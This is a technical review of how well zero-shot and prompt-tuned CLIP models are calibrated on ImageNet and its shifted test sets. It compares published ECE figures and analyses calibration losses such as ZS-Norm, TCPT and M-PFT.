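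It isn't clear whether averaging makes CLIP overconfident or underconfident on sketches. Averaging logits can move confidence either way. The top class keeps a clear lead if the four templates agree on it, but the lead shrinks if they disagree. One hint comes from ResNet-50, whose ECE on ImageNet-A fell by 4.3 points while its accuracy rose by only 1.0. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by about 3 points. A similar drop on sketches would push it towards underconfidence, but ViT-B/16 shows no such improvement in ECE on ImageNet-A.

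Changing the wording of the prompt template can change CLIP's measured calibration. With "an example of", ViT-B/16 has an ECE of 3.65 on ImageNet, although its accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than with "a photo of a". A calibration method can therefore look better or worse depending on which prompt is used for the zero-shot baseline. Yoon and colleagues also compared 80 templates, which led to their method for spreading text features apart.

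### Overconfident or underconfident

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram would, but Yoon and colleagues drew theirs for StanfordCars, a collection of car photographs, and Jiang and colleagues' diagrams for ImageNet-A show CLIP after adaptation. Whether OpenAI's untuned models are overconfident or underconfident on the shifted sets has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

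ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet-A cannot all be underconfidence. If it were, the model's average confidence would be its accuracy minus its calibration error, or 21.7 − 21.3 = 0.4%, but with 200 classes the top class always has a probability of at least 0.5%. If the error is all overconfidence, ResNet-50 is 43% confident on average and right 22% of the time.

For ViT-B/16, test-time tuning with TPT gives a clue to whether CLIP starts out overconfident or underconfident. TPT raises confidence, and reaching the same final calibration error takes a larger rise if CLIP starts out underconfident, because the added confidence must first close the gap between confidence and accuracy. The next table shows how much confidence TPT must have added in each case, calculated from Yoon and colleagues' accuracy and ECE before and after tuning. The calculation assumes that the errors in all bins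 have the same sign and that CLIP is overconfident after TPT.

| Test set | Points added if CLIP was overconfident before | Points added if CLIP was underconfident before |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11 | 15 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10 | 16 |
| ImageNet-R | 3 | 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13 | 22 |
| ImageNet-A | 13 | 30 |

Jiang and colleagues measured the rise in confidence directly on ImageNet-A and found that TPT added 12.9 points on the 83% of images where it kept CLIP's original prediction. This is consistent with CLIP being overconfident before tuning and makes a rise of 30 points very unlikely. If TPT adds about as much confidence on other datasets, zero-shot ViT-B/16 is overconfident on ImageNet-Sketch too. It is probably slightly overconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, though the two possibilities are closer together there.

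ImageNet-R is the exception, because a typical rise in confidence of about 11 points fits the results there only if CLIP was underconfident before tuning. This is weak evidence on its own, since confidence on ImageNet-R is already high and may have less room to rise.

A second adaptation method, TDA, provides similar evidence. It stores features from earlier test images and uses them to adjust later predictions. Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered ViT-B/16's ECE on ImageNet-R from 3.54 to 1.50. Where TDA had made a prediction less uncertain than the zero-shot one, they then lowered its confidence until its entropy matched the zero-shot level. This raised ECE to 4.48. Lowering confidence can't increase overconfidence, so most of the new error must be underconfidence. The zero-shot model had similar entropy, so it was probably underconfident too.

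On ImageNet-A, TDA had the opposite effect. On the 90% of images where it kept the original prediction, it raised confidence by 8.78 points and ECE by 8.59 points. Accuracy on these images can't have changed, so nearly all of the added confidence became calibration error, as it would in a model that was already overconfident.

The same model can be overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others. Jiang and colleagues also show a reliability diagram for Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, where zero-shot ViT-B/16 is right 93% of the time but underconfident in most bins. The model may tend to be underconfident on easy sets and overconfident on hard ones, although its calibration error on ImageNet, where it is 67% accurate, isn't large in either direction. It is unclear whether ResNet-50 is overconfident or underconfident on ImageNet-R, because the TPT calculation gives a rise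 of 10 or 14 points and both are plausible. Its calibration error there is small in any case.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) contradicts the finding of underconfidence on ImageNet-R. In its reliability diagrams for ImageNet and ImageNet-R, CLIP's points lie consistently below the diagonal, which means it was overconfident on both. Ordinary supervised classifiers were slightly underconfident on ImageNet-R and had lower ECE than CLIP, although CLIP was more accurate. The diagrams measure calibration directly, so they are better evidence than an inference from adapted models, but only for the CLIP models they show. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is probably a little underconfident on ImageNet-R, but this isn't true of CLIP models in general.

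### Training data and architecture

Differences in training data could explain that conflict. Versions of CLIP trained on LAION or other datasets can have the same architecture as OpenAI's models but different calibration.

Early studies by Minderer and colleagues (2021) and Galil and colleagues (2023) reported that CLIP was better calibrated than other ImageNet models, according to Tu, Deng and colleagues in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (2024).

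*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) made a broader comparison, testing 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers on images including ImageNet, all four shifted sets and two further collections. The CLIP models, however, were not consistently better calibrated than the classifiers, and the source and amount of their training data strongly influenced their calibration.

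A later study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), traced the earlier good results mainly to models trained on WIT, the collection that OpenAI used for the original CLIP. Models trained on LAION-80M, which has 80 million image-text pairs, were clearly worse. The two models that Yoon and colleagues tested are both OpenAI's, so other CLIP models with the same encoder may not match their low ECE on most of the sets.

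The evidence on architecture is weaker. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* argues that training data and the training objective may affect calibration more than architecture, which it says Minderer and colleagues had considered the main factor. It bases this on its CLIP models, which had higher ECE than supervised ones despite their better accuracy on ImageNet-R. The figures from Yoon and colleagues partly support this view. Their two models were trained on the same data with different image encoders, and their ECE differs by less than two points on every set except ImageNet-A, where it differs by almost 13. Architecture seems to matter there, but ImageNet-A is also the only set whose images were chosen using a particular architecture.

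Tu and colleagues extended the comparison to 35 vision-language models, with training sets ranging from 3 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. Before any correction, some ordinary ImageNet classifiers had lower ECE than the vision-language models on ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Average confidence was also an imperfect guide to which vision-language models were more accurate, accounting for about 60% of the variation in accuracy on each shifted set (R² of about 0.6).

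Much of this error came from the overall scale of the logits. Fitting one temperature per model on ImageNet photographs lowered the average ECE of the vision-language models to about 5 points but raised that of the ImageNet classifiers to about 15. OpenAI's models need less of this correction, since ViT-B/16 already has an ECE of 5 points or less on every set except ImageNet-A.

### Newer models

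Jiang and colleagues (2026) and Liang and colleagues (2026) still use OpenAI's 2021 CLIP ViT-B/16 as their main model, although more accurate alternatives have existed for some time. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports accuracies of 78.2% on ImageNet and 71.4% on ImageNet-V2 for a model of similar size, compared with 68.3% and 61.9% for CLIP. The newer model is about ten points more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops 6.8 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, slightly more than CLIP's 6.4. Its average confidence would have to fall by a similar amount for it to stay as well calibrated on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet.

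CLIP's calibration figures may not carry over to SigLIP models, which are trained differently. CLIP is trained to match each image to the right caption in a group, using a softmax over the captions much like the one applied to class prompts at test time. SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or not, so its training never required the scores to form a probability distribution over classes.

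*Language as a Label* (2025) compared SigLIP with two models trained like CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and the later MetaCLIP 2, on a small set of images of everyday postures. SigLIP spread its scores more evenly over the classes. Using one temperature for all the models brought confidence closer to accuracy for the two CLIP-style models, but SigLIP remained comparatively miscalibrated. The size of the effect may not transfer to ImageNet, since classifying postures is a very different task, but the difference in training applies to any set of classes.

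## What happens when a prompt trained on ImageNet meets shifted images

The text features of a trained CoOp prompt stay fixed when the images change. The model's calibration on the new images depends on how much the training raised its confidence and how much of the accuracy gain carries over.

### How cross-entropy changes confidence

Training adjusts the prompt in whatever direction lowers the cross-entropy loss. The effect of each logit on the loss is

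$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{ce}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives the correct class 88% and a single rival 12%. The derivatives are −0.12 and +0.12, so the loss falls if the correct logit rises and the rival's drops. At 99% the pull is weaker, 0.01, but it never reaches zero. An image with 88% on the wrong class pulls the other way with a strength of 0.88, so a few confident mistakes can hold back many correct answers.

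In a simplified case, the balance point is easy to find. Suppose there are two classes, every training image gets the same confidence *c*, and a share *q* of the predictions is correct. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = -q \ln c - (1-q)\ln(1-c)$$

and it is lowest at *c* = *q*. Cross-entropy therefore leads to calibrated confidence on the training images, as long as the prompt can reach that point. If 95% of the training predictions are correct, the logit gap settles at 2.94, which gives 95% confidence. If sketches have the same gap but only 80% of the predictions are correct, the model is 15 points overconfident on them.

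A learned prompt can also leave the model underconfident on the classes it was trained on. This happens if accuracy rises faster than the prompt can widen the gaps between class scores. CoOp can widen them only by moving the text features through a few shared vectors, because CLIP's logit scale stays at 100.

### Text features that move apart

*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2025) traces the miscalibration of both CoOp and KgCoOp to the text features. CoOp's cross-entropy training increases the divergence between the text features of different classes, which makes the model overconfident on new classes. KgCoOp penalises movement away from the hand-written prompt's text features, which keeps confidence near its level before tuning. Accuracy on the trained classes still rises, so KgCoOp becomes underconfident on them.

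Results from Sharifdeen and colleagues fit this account on ImageNet, where they trained each prompt on half of the classes:

| Method | Accuracy, trained classes | ECE, trained classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 72.40% | 1.51 | 2.09 |
| CoOp | 75.60% | 1.65 | 10.69 |
| KgCoOp | 75.75% | 2.52 | 1.84 |
| MaPLe | 76.71% | 2.27 | 1.93 |

CoOp's error is large only on the new classes. KgCoOp has the highest error on the trained classes and the lowest on the new ones.

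The KgCoOp pattern is stronger where training raises accuracy more. On a dataset of flower photographs, KgCoOp raised accuracy on the trained classes from 71.80% to 95.16%, and ECE rose from 3.11 to 12.12. Given these ECE values, average confidence was at most 74.9% before training and at least 83.0% after, so it rose by at least 8 points while accuracy rose by 23.

Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, a paper on a calibration loss, describe a different change among the trained classes. They argue that prompt training pulls the text features of these classes together, which limits how confident the model can be. For two classes *j* and *k* whose text features are separated by an angle θ, the logit gap obeys

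$$|z_j - z_k| = 100\,\bigl|f \cdot (w_j - w_k)\bigr| \le 200 \sin(\theta/2)$$

This limit is too loose to explain underconfidence by itself. Two text features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 still allow a logit gap of up to about 45, and a gap of 4.6 already gives 99% confidence between two classes. The left side of the formula is more informative. If training halves the difference between two text features without changing its direction, every image's logit gap between those classes halves too. Ahamed and colleagues also report only a weak correlation across datasets between their angular measure and ECE on the trained classes.

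### A wider range of logits

Earlier work on ordinary classifiers attributed overconfidence to the norm, or overall length, of the logit vector. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) argue that the range matters, meaning the largest logit minus the smallest.

If all logits are non-negative, adding the same positive number to each makes the logit vector longer but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A longer vector therefore does not necessarily mean higher confidence. Multiplying every logit by a number above 1 widens their range and raises confidence, just as a temperature below 1 does.

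Logits can have a smaller norm but a wider range, as a two-class example shows. Logits of 27 and 25 have a norm of 36.8 and a range of 2, and give 88% confidence. Logits of 22 and 19 have a norm of 29.1, but give 95% confidence because their range is 3. Murugesan and colleagues observed the same pattern in adapted CLIP models, which had smaller logit norms, wider logit ranges and worse calibration than zero-shot CLIP.

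They also tested the explanation by rescaling each image's CoOp logits to the range that zero-shot CLIP gives for that image, which left the predicted classes unchanged. Average ECE on the shifted sets fell from 10.97 to 7.82 for ResNet-50 and from 6.61 to 4.90 for ViT-B/16. Zero-shot CLIP has 7.18 and 4.78, so restoring the range removed most of the error that training had added. Any reduction in confidence would help an overconfident model somewhat, but here the zero-shot range set the size of the reduction in advance. Halving that range raised ResNet-50's ECE to 24.44.

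Logit range is still only a rough guide to confidence. With logits of 27, 25 and 20, confidence is 88%. Lowering the last logit to 10 more than doubles the range but leaves confidence at 88%. Lowering the middle logit to 24 doesn't change the range but raises confidence to 95%. The proof covers only the case where all logits grow in proportion. With 1,000 classes, the smallest logit may belong to a class that barely affects the prediction.

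### Which explanation fits when only the images change

For CoOp, the two diagnoses describe different steps of the same calculation. CoOp's image features are identical to those of zero-shot CLIP, so its logit range on a sketch can be wider than CLIP's only because its text features have changed. Wang, Li and Wei examine the change in text features, and Murugesan and colleagues measure its effect on the logits.

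The logit-range diagnosis applies directly to the shifted sets, since Murugesan and colleagues compared logit ranges on them. The part of the text-feature diagnosis about new classes does not apply to them.

KgCoOp's underconfidence should carry over to shifted images in a weaker form. It arises because accuracy rises more than confidence. If a prompt raises accuracy less on sketches than on photographs, but raises confidence by a similar amount on both, the model will be less underconfident on sketches and may become overconfident.

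### How much calibration error training adds

Murugesan and colleagues compared CoOp with several adapters, which train extra parameters applied to CLIP's output features instead of training a prompt. TaskRes adds a trainable correction to the text features. CLIP-Adapter adds small network layers after an encoder. ZS-LP trains a linear classifier that starts from CLIP's text features. The table gives averages over the four shifted sets.

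| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 40.62% | 7.18 | 57.15% | 4.78 |
| CoOp | 40.86% | 10.97 | 58.41% | 6.61 |
| TaskRes | 41.18% | 11.25 | 58.01% | 7.52 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 34.07% | 15.45 | 50.61% | 7.82 |
| ZS-LP | 36.33% | 18.56 | 53.58% | 12.93 |

CoOp raises ResNet-50's average accuracy by only 0.24 points but raises its ECE by 3.79 points, about half of the original ECE. For ViT-B/16, ECE rises less, by 1.83 points. CoOp is the best calibrated of the trained methods in the table, though TaskRes comes close.

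TaskRes also gives a clue to where CoOp's extra error comes from. Like CoOp, it changes the text features but not the image features, and its ResNet-50 averages are almost the same as CoOp's. As with TPT, we can estimate the added confidence from accuracy and ECE on each set. If the model is overconfident before and after training, the added confidence equals the change in accuracy plus the change in ECE.

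| Test set | Zero-shot ECE | TaskRes ECE | Change in accuracy | Estimated rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.25 | 4.91 | +3.6 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.17 | 9.13 | −0.7 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.32 | 27.52 | −1.4 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.98 | 3.42 | +0.7 | 3.2 |

Training the prompt adds about 5 points of confidence on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, whether accuracy rises or falls. The increase on ImageNet-R is similar, at 5.1 points, if zero-shot CLIP is slightly underconfident there before training. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs resemble the training images, a rise in accuracy offsets most of the added confidence. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, accuracy drops slightly, and all the added confidence becomes calibration error. CoOp probably behaves similarly, given how close the averages are, but this is an inference from a related method.

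With ViT-B/16, CLIP-Adapter loses 6.5 points of accuracy, while its ECE rises by only 3.0. If the model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have fallen by about 3.5 points, and it became more overconfident only because its accuracy fell further.

Unlike prompts or adapters, fine-tuning the whole model changes the encoders themselves. A sketch's image feature can then change even if no sketch appeared in training. Murugesan and colleagues cite earlier findings that such fine-tuning makes CLIP less robust to shifted images, especially when training data is scarce. Those findings concern accuracy, but lower accuracy also adds to overconfidence unless confidence falls too. CoOp and KgCoOp avoid this source of error because they freeze the image encoder, but their new text features can still add confidence.

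### MaPLe's lower error

MaPLe appears to break the pattern, with lower average ECE than zero-shot CLIP. Ahamed and colleagues report these figures for ViT-B/16:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 72.40% | 60.87% | 46.09% | 47.81% | 75.41% |
| MaPLe accuracy | 76.71% | 67.35% | 53.35% | 68.31% | 85.22% |
| Zero-shot ECE | 1.51 | 2.43 | 4.88 | 8.34 | 2.42 |
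| MaPLe ECE | 2.27 | 3.14 | 3.94 | 2.52 | 3.14 |

The published averages of 3.92 for zero-shot CLIP and 3.00 for MaPLe include ImageNet itself. Over the four shifted sets alone, the averages are 4.52 and 3.19. Sharifdeen and colleagues report matching MaPLe figures on every set, and therefore the same 3.19 average, so their paper does not provide an independent measurement.

MaPLe's improvement in average ECE over zero-shot CLIP comes entirely from ImageNet-A. Without that set, the average ECE is 3.24 for zero-shot CLIP and 3.41 for MaPLe. MaPLe has slightly lower ECE on sketches and slightly higher ECE on the other two sets. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A is 20.5 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's, a suspiciously large gain. Murugesan and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 60.07% for MaPLe on the four sets, compared with 68.56% in the 2026 tests, which suggests that the 2026 tests used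 fewer classes.

### Whether two errors cancel

MaPLe's calibration error may be low because two opposite errors offset each other. Prompt training tends to leave a model underconfident on the classes it was trained on, and shifted images tend to push it towards overconfidence. A prompt-trained model whose confidence starts below its accuracy could therefore be better calibrated on harder images than zero-shot CLIP.

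The published figures allow a rough test of whether each shift changes the gap (confidence minus accuracy) by the same amount for MaPLe and zero-shot CLIP. This requires assuming that MaPLe is underconfident on ImageNet by its full ECE of 2.27 and that CLIP is overconfident by 1.51, which puts MaPLe's gap 3.78 points below CLIP's. If the shifts affect both gaps equally, this difference should be the same on every shifted set. In the table, positive numbers mean overconfidence, and CLIP is assumed to be underconfident on ImageNet-R, as indirect evidence suggests.

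| Test set | Zero-shot gap | Predicted MaPLe gap | Measured MaPLe ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +2.43 | −1.35 | 3.14 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +4.88 | +1.10 | 3.94 |
| ImageNet-A | +8.34 | +4.56 | 2.52 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.42 | −6.20 | 3.14 |

The predicted gaps have an average size of 3.30, close to the measured average of 3.19, but the agreement is accidental. Since ECE can't be smaller than the average gap, the predictions for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are too large. The ImageNet-R prediction also depends on CLIP being underconfident there, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that CLIP is overconfident on ImageNet-A. A lower starting point can't explain MaPLe's result on ImageNet-A, which is probably due more to the jump in accuracy.

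CoOp's results also limit how much cancellation can explain. In the tests by Sharifdeen and colleagues, its ECE on the trained ImageNet classes was 1.65, so it can't have been underconfident by more than that on average. Such slight underconfidence could offset little of the overconfidence caused by a shift, and CoOp's average ECE on the shifted sets is indeed higher than zero-shot CLIP's.

ImageNet-R offers better evidence of cancellation, though in the opposite direction. The original model seems to be underconfident on these images, and training offsets this by raising its confidence. With ViT-B/16, ZS-LP raised ECE by 8 points on ImageNet-V2 and by 12 on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but only from 3.56 to 3.72 on ImageNet-R. If the model went from underconfident to overconfident on ImageNet-R, the gap between its confidence and accuracy moved by 7.3 points, much as it did on ImageNet-V2.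 CLIP-Adapter lowered ECE on ImageNet-R from 3.56 to 1.43, while accuracy fell by 10 points.

KgCoOp would be a better test of the original hypothesis because its penalty should keep confidence low while accuracy rises. Murugesan and colleagues, Sharifdeen and colleagues, and Ahamed and colleagues left it out of their tests on the shifted sets. If cancellation works as proposed, KgCoOp should be less overconfident than CoOp on ImageNet-A and more underconfident on ImageNet-R.

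The hypothesis that MaPLe shifts from underconfidence to overconfidence as the images change is still an inference. The reliability diagrams by Sharifdeen and colleagues compare trained classes with new ones, not ImageNet with shifted images. Reliability diagrams for the same MaPLe prompt on ImageNet and on each shifted set, alongside diagrams for zero-shot CLIP with the same class list, would show whether the shift occurs.

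## Training losses designed to keep learned prompts calibrated

Cross-entropy rewards a prompt for any rise in the probability of the correct class, even when the model is already confident enough. Most calibration losses counter this by adding a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda R$$

The penalty *R* grows when training changes something that affects confidence, such as the range of the logits or the position of the text features, and the weight λ sets how much *R* contributes to the total loss. KgCoOp's penalty already has this form. Calibration losses are used only during training, so they add no computation when the model classifies an image.

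### Keeping logits in the zero-shot range

Murugesan and colleagues, who blame overconfidence on a wider logit range, proposed two ways to keep that range close to zero-shot CLIP's during training. ZS-Norm (zero-shot normalisation) has no extra term. It rescales the logits of each training image before they enter the cross-entropy:

$$z_i' = \frac{z^{0}_{\max} - z^{0}_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}\,(z_i - z_{\min}) + z^{0}_{\min}$$

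Here *z*<sup>0</sup> denotes zero-shot CLIP's logits on the same image, and max and min are taken over all classes. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives three classes logits of 27, 25 and 20, for a confidence of 88%, and the learned prompt gives them 30, 24 and 15, for a confidence of 99.8%. ZS-Norm rescales the learned logits to 27, 24.2 and 20, which lowers the confidence to 94%.

Doubling every learned logit would leave the rescaled logits unchanged, so widening the range does not reduce the training loss. Training can still raise confidence by pushing the other classes' logits towards the bottom of the range. For example, logits of 27, 20 and 20 have the zero-shot range but give 99.8% confidence.

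The other loss, called Penalty, leaves the logits alone and charges for each one that falls outside the zero-shot range:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\max(0,\, z_i - z^{0}_{\max}) + \max(0,\, z^{0}_{\min} - z_i)\right]$$

In the example, 30 is 3 above the zero-shot maximum and 15 is 5 below the minimum, so Penalty adds 8λ to the loss for this image. Penalty also penalizes some changes that don't affect confidence. Adding 4 to each of the zero-shot logits leaves every probability unchanged but adds 6λ to the loss.

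Both losses take their reference range from ImageNet photographs, whereas SaLS, a post-hoc method from the same paper, takes it from the test image. The losses can help on sketches only if text features that give a normal range on photographs also give one on sketches. Murugesan and colleagues reported better calibration on shifted images for adapters, trained prompts and test-time tuning. In later tests on MaPLe, described below, calibration got worse.

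### Penalising confident mistakes

Khan and Syed (2025), in *technical report on logit redistribution for better domain generalization in low-shot classification*, propose a loss that targets only the training images a model gets wrong. For an image whose correct class is *y*, the confidence misalignment penalty (CMP) is

$$\text{CMP} = \frac{p_y}{\sum_{j:\, p_j > p_y} p_j}$$

The sum runs over the wrong classes that have a higher probability than the correct one. To move probability from these classes to the correct one, training adds the average penalty to the loss with a weight of 0.01.

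The printed formula works against this aim. If the correct class has a probability of 20% and a single wrong class has 60%, the penalty is 0.33. If training improves these to 30% and 50%, the penalty rises to 0.60. A much worse mistake, with 1% on the correct class and 90% on a wrong one, has a penalty of only 0.01. Since training minimises the loss, the term encourages confident mistakes. The code behind the experiments may differ from the formula. If it doesn't, the term should still have little effect on misclassified images because its weight is so small. With two classes and 20% on the correct one, the cross-entropy gradient points in the right direction and is about 320 times as large as the term's weighted gradient.

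Khan and Syed nevertheless report lower ECE on the shifted sets for all five prompt methods they tested, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and eight training images per class. One, ProDA, learns a distribution of prompts instead of a single prompt. The table's averages are calculated from the results for each set, and the published average for MaPLe without CMP is slightly higher, at 6.48.

| Method | Average shifted ECE | With CMP | Change in ImageNet-A accuracy | Change in ImageNet-A ECE |
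|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 8.05 | 7.32 | +1.1 | −0.42 |
| CoCoOp | 6.84 | 6.15 | +1.9 | −0.97 |
| ProDA | 8.10 | 7.32 | −1.9 | +0.04 |
| MaPLe | 6.24 | 5.26 | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| KgCoOp | 7.38 | 6.92 | +2.4 | −0.7 |

The ImageNet-A results suggest that calibration improved there because accuracy rose, not because confidence fell. Wherever ECE fell, accuracy rose by more points than ECE fell. If these models are overconfident on ImageNet-A, as zero-shot CLIP seems to be, their average confidence rose by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On ImageNet itself, ECE rose for all five methods, by at most 0.76 points.

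These results also include KgCoOp, which most tests on shifted images omit. Without CMP, its ECE on ImageNet-A is 14.1, about twice CoOp's 6.77. This counts against the idea that underconfidence from training cancels overconfidence from the shift. However, the evidence is limited because ECE does not show the direction of the error, and MaPLe's ECE of 13.5 on the same set is far above the 2.52 that other researchers measured.

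CMP is only slightly better calibrated than the older method of Murugesan and colleagues. In another comparison by Khan and Syed, the average ECE on the shifted sets was 5.01 for zero-shot CLIP, 4.85 for the older method, and 4.71 for CMP.

### Anchoring words that are not classes

Wang, Li and Wei designed dynamic outlier regularisation (DOR) to avoid the underconfidence that KgCoOp's penalty causes on trained classes. At each training step, DOR samples words that are not among the training classes and penalises movement in their text features only:

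$$R_{\text{DOR}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[1 - \cos(w_b, w_b^{\text{CLIP}})\right]$$

The sum runs over the *B* sampled words. All words share the same trained context vectors, so a prompt that leaves the sampled words in place should also work well on new class names. The trained classes can move more freely.

That trade-off suits new classes better than new images. The shifted sets contain no new classes, so DOR does not apply its loss to the text features that determine confidence on them. It still constrains those features slightly through the shared vectors, but less directly than KgCoOp does.

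### Larger margins and matched moments

Sharifdeen and colleagues add two terms to the cross-entropy, in a method that later work calls TCPT. One acts on the margin, the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival:

$$m_i = z_{i,y_i} - \max_{j \ne y_i} z_{i,j}, \qquad R_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\bar{m} + \beta\,\text{Var}(m)$$

Here *m̄* is the average margin in a batch of eight images and Var(*m*) is the variance of those margins. The average term raises the margins to counter underconfidence on trained classes, while the variance term penalizes batches in which a few images have far larger margins than the rest.

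With the weights Sharifdeen and colleagues use, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the margin term pushes an image's margin up unless it already exceeds the batch average by about α/2β, or 5 logits. Raising all margins together always lowers this term, by 0.1 for each logit. In a two-class case, the cross-entropy gradient falls below 0.1 once confidence passes 90%, so the margin term then pushes confidence up more strongly than cross-entropy does.

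Moving text features further apart helps on training images, where the label identifies the class that should score highest. On a misclassified test image, it can increase the margin by which the wrong class outscores the others. Sharifdeen and colleagues describe this problem for new classes, and it applies equally to a sketch whose features are closest to the wrong prompt.

Their other term holds the text features as a group to their zero-shot arrangement:

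$$R_{\text{mom}} = \lVert \mu - \mu^{0} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Sigma - \Sigma^{0} \rVert_F^2$$

The vector μ is the average text feature over a batch of classes, and the matrix Σ is the covariance of those features, which describes how far they spread in each direction. The superscript 0 marks the same quantities under the hand-written prompt. The second part sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two covariance matrices. The features of individual classes can still move. Two classes could even swap features without changing μ or Σ, though the cross-entropy would then rise sharply.

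Unlike the margin term, moment matching has a consequence for every possible image. For an image feature *f*, the variance of the logits over the classes is

$$\text{Var}_i(z_i) = 100^2\, f^{\top} \Sigma f$$

If Σ matches its zero-shot value, the logits of a sketch are spread as widely as they were under zero-shot CLIP, even though training included no sketches. This holds only if the image feature stays the same, as it does in CoOp and KgCoOp but not in MaPLe. Even then, matching the spread over all classes may not preserve confidence, which depends mainly on the few classes closest to the image.

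An ablation on new classes indicates that most of the calibration improvement comes from moment matching. Going by the figures for each dataset, MaPLe's average ECE across ten datasets is 6.15 with cross-entropy alone and does not change when the margin term is added. Adding moment matching as well lowers it to 4.48. Replacing moment matching with a rule that ties each text feature to its own zero-shot position gives 5.17, so moment matching, the looser constraint, worked better.

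### Angles between text features

M-PFT, the method of Ahamed and colleagues, also tries to separate the classes while keeping them near their zero-shot positions, but it defines both aims as angles between text features:

$$R_{\text{min-max}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{k \neq j} \cos(w_j, w_k), \qquad R_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \theta_j^2$$

The min-max term pushes each of the *N* classes away from its nearest neighbour. In the anchor term, θ<sub>j</sub> is the angle between class *j*'s learned and zero-shot text features. The weights are 0.4 for the min-max term and 1.4 for the anchor term.

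The case for separation rests on the limit that the angle θ between two text features sets on their logit gap. With only these two classes, it also limits confidence:

$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-200 \sin(\theta/2))}$$

The limit on confidence reaches 90% when two classes' features are about 1.3° apart and 99% at about 2.6°, so it matters only for classes whose features nearly coincide. Moving the features further apart can also raise confidence that is already well below the limit, because it widens the gap between the two logits, but this happens for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

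The anchor has a similar limit, which is more useful for shifted images because it applies to sketches as well as photographs. If a text feature turns by 1°, its logit changes by at most 1.75 on any image whose feature stays the same. If the text features of two classes both turn by 1°, the gap between their logits could change by up to 3.5, enough to raise confidence from 88% to 99.6%. The limit therefore guarantees little unless the anchor holds the text features to well within a degree.

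M-PFT's anchor is nearly the same as KgCoOp's penalty. For features of length 1 at an angle θ of 10°, KgCoOp's penalty and M-PFT's θ² (in radians) are both 0.030, while DOR's measure is half as large. M-PFT differs from KgCoOp mainly by adding the min-max term and using a weight of 1.4 instead of 8.

Tests on MaPLe bear out this division of labour. These are averages over ten datasets other than ImageNet:

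| Loss | ECE, trained classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.29 | 6.18 |
| With min-max term | 2.49 | 6.80 |
| With anchor term | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| With both | 2.80 | 4.08 |

Separation alone improves calibration on the trained classes but worsens it on the new ones, where accuracy also drops by 3.6 points. Almost all of the calibration improvement on new classes comes from the anchor. The shifted sets share features with both cases, since their class names are familiar but the model makes more mistakes on them than on ImageNet photographs.

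### Results on the shifted sets

MaPLe is the only prompt method for which TCPT and M-PFT have results on the shifted sets. In their supplement, Sharifdeen and colleagues also rerun ZS-Norm and Penalty with MaPLe, and Ahamed and colleagues add results for M-PFT. All of these results use ViT-B/16 and 16 training images per class.

| ECE | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average |
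|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe, no calibration loss | 3.14 | 3.94 | 2.52 | 3.14 | 3.19 |
| ZS-Norm | 3.41 | 4.12 | 6.98 | 7.13 | 5.41 |
| Penalty | 3.61 | 4.62 | 7.48 | 7.33 | 5.76 |
| TCPT | 3.09 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 2.05 | 2.82 |
| M-PFT | 1.52 | 2.02 | 2.45 | 2.13 | 2.03 |

ZS-Norm and Penalty raise the average calibration error by more than two points. Nearly all of the increase is on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Accuracy on those two datasets changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the increase in error must come from changes in confidence.

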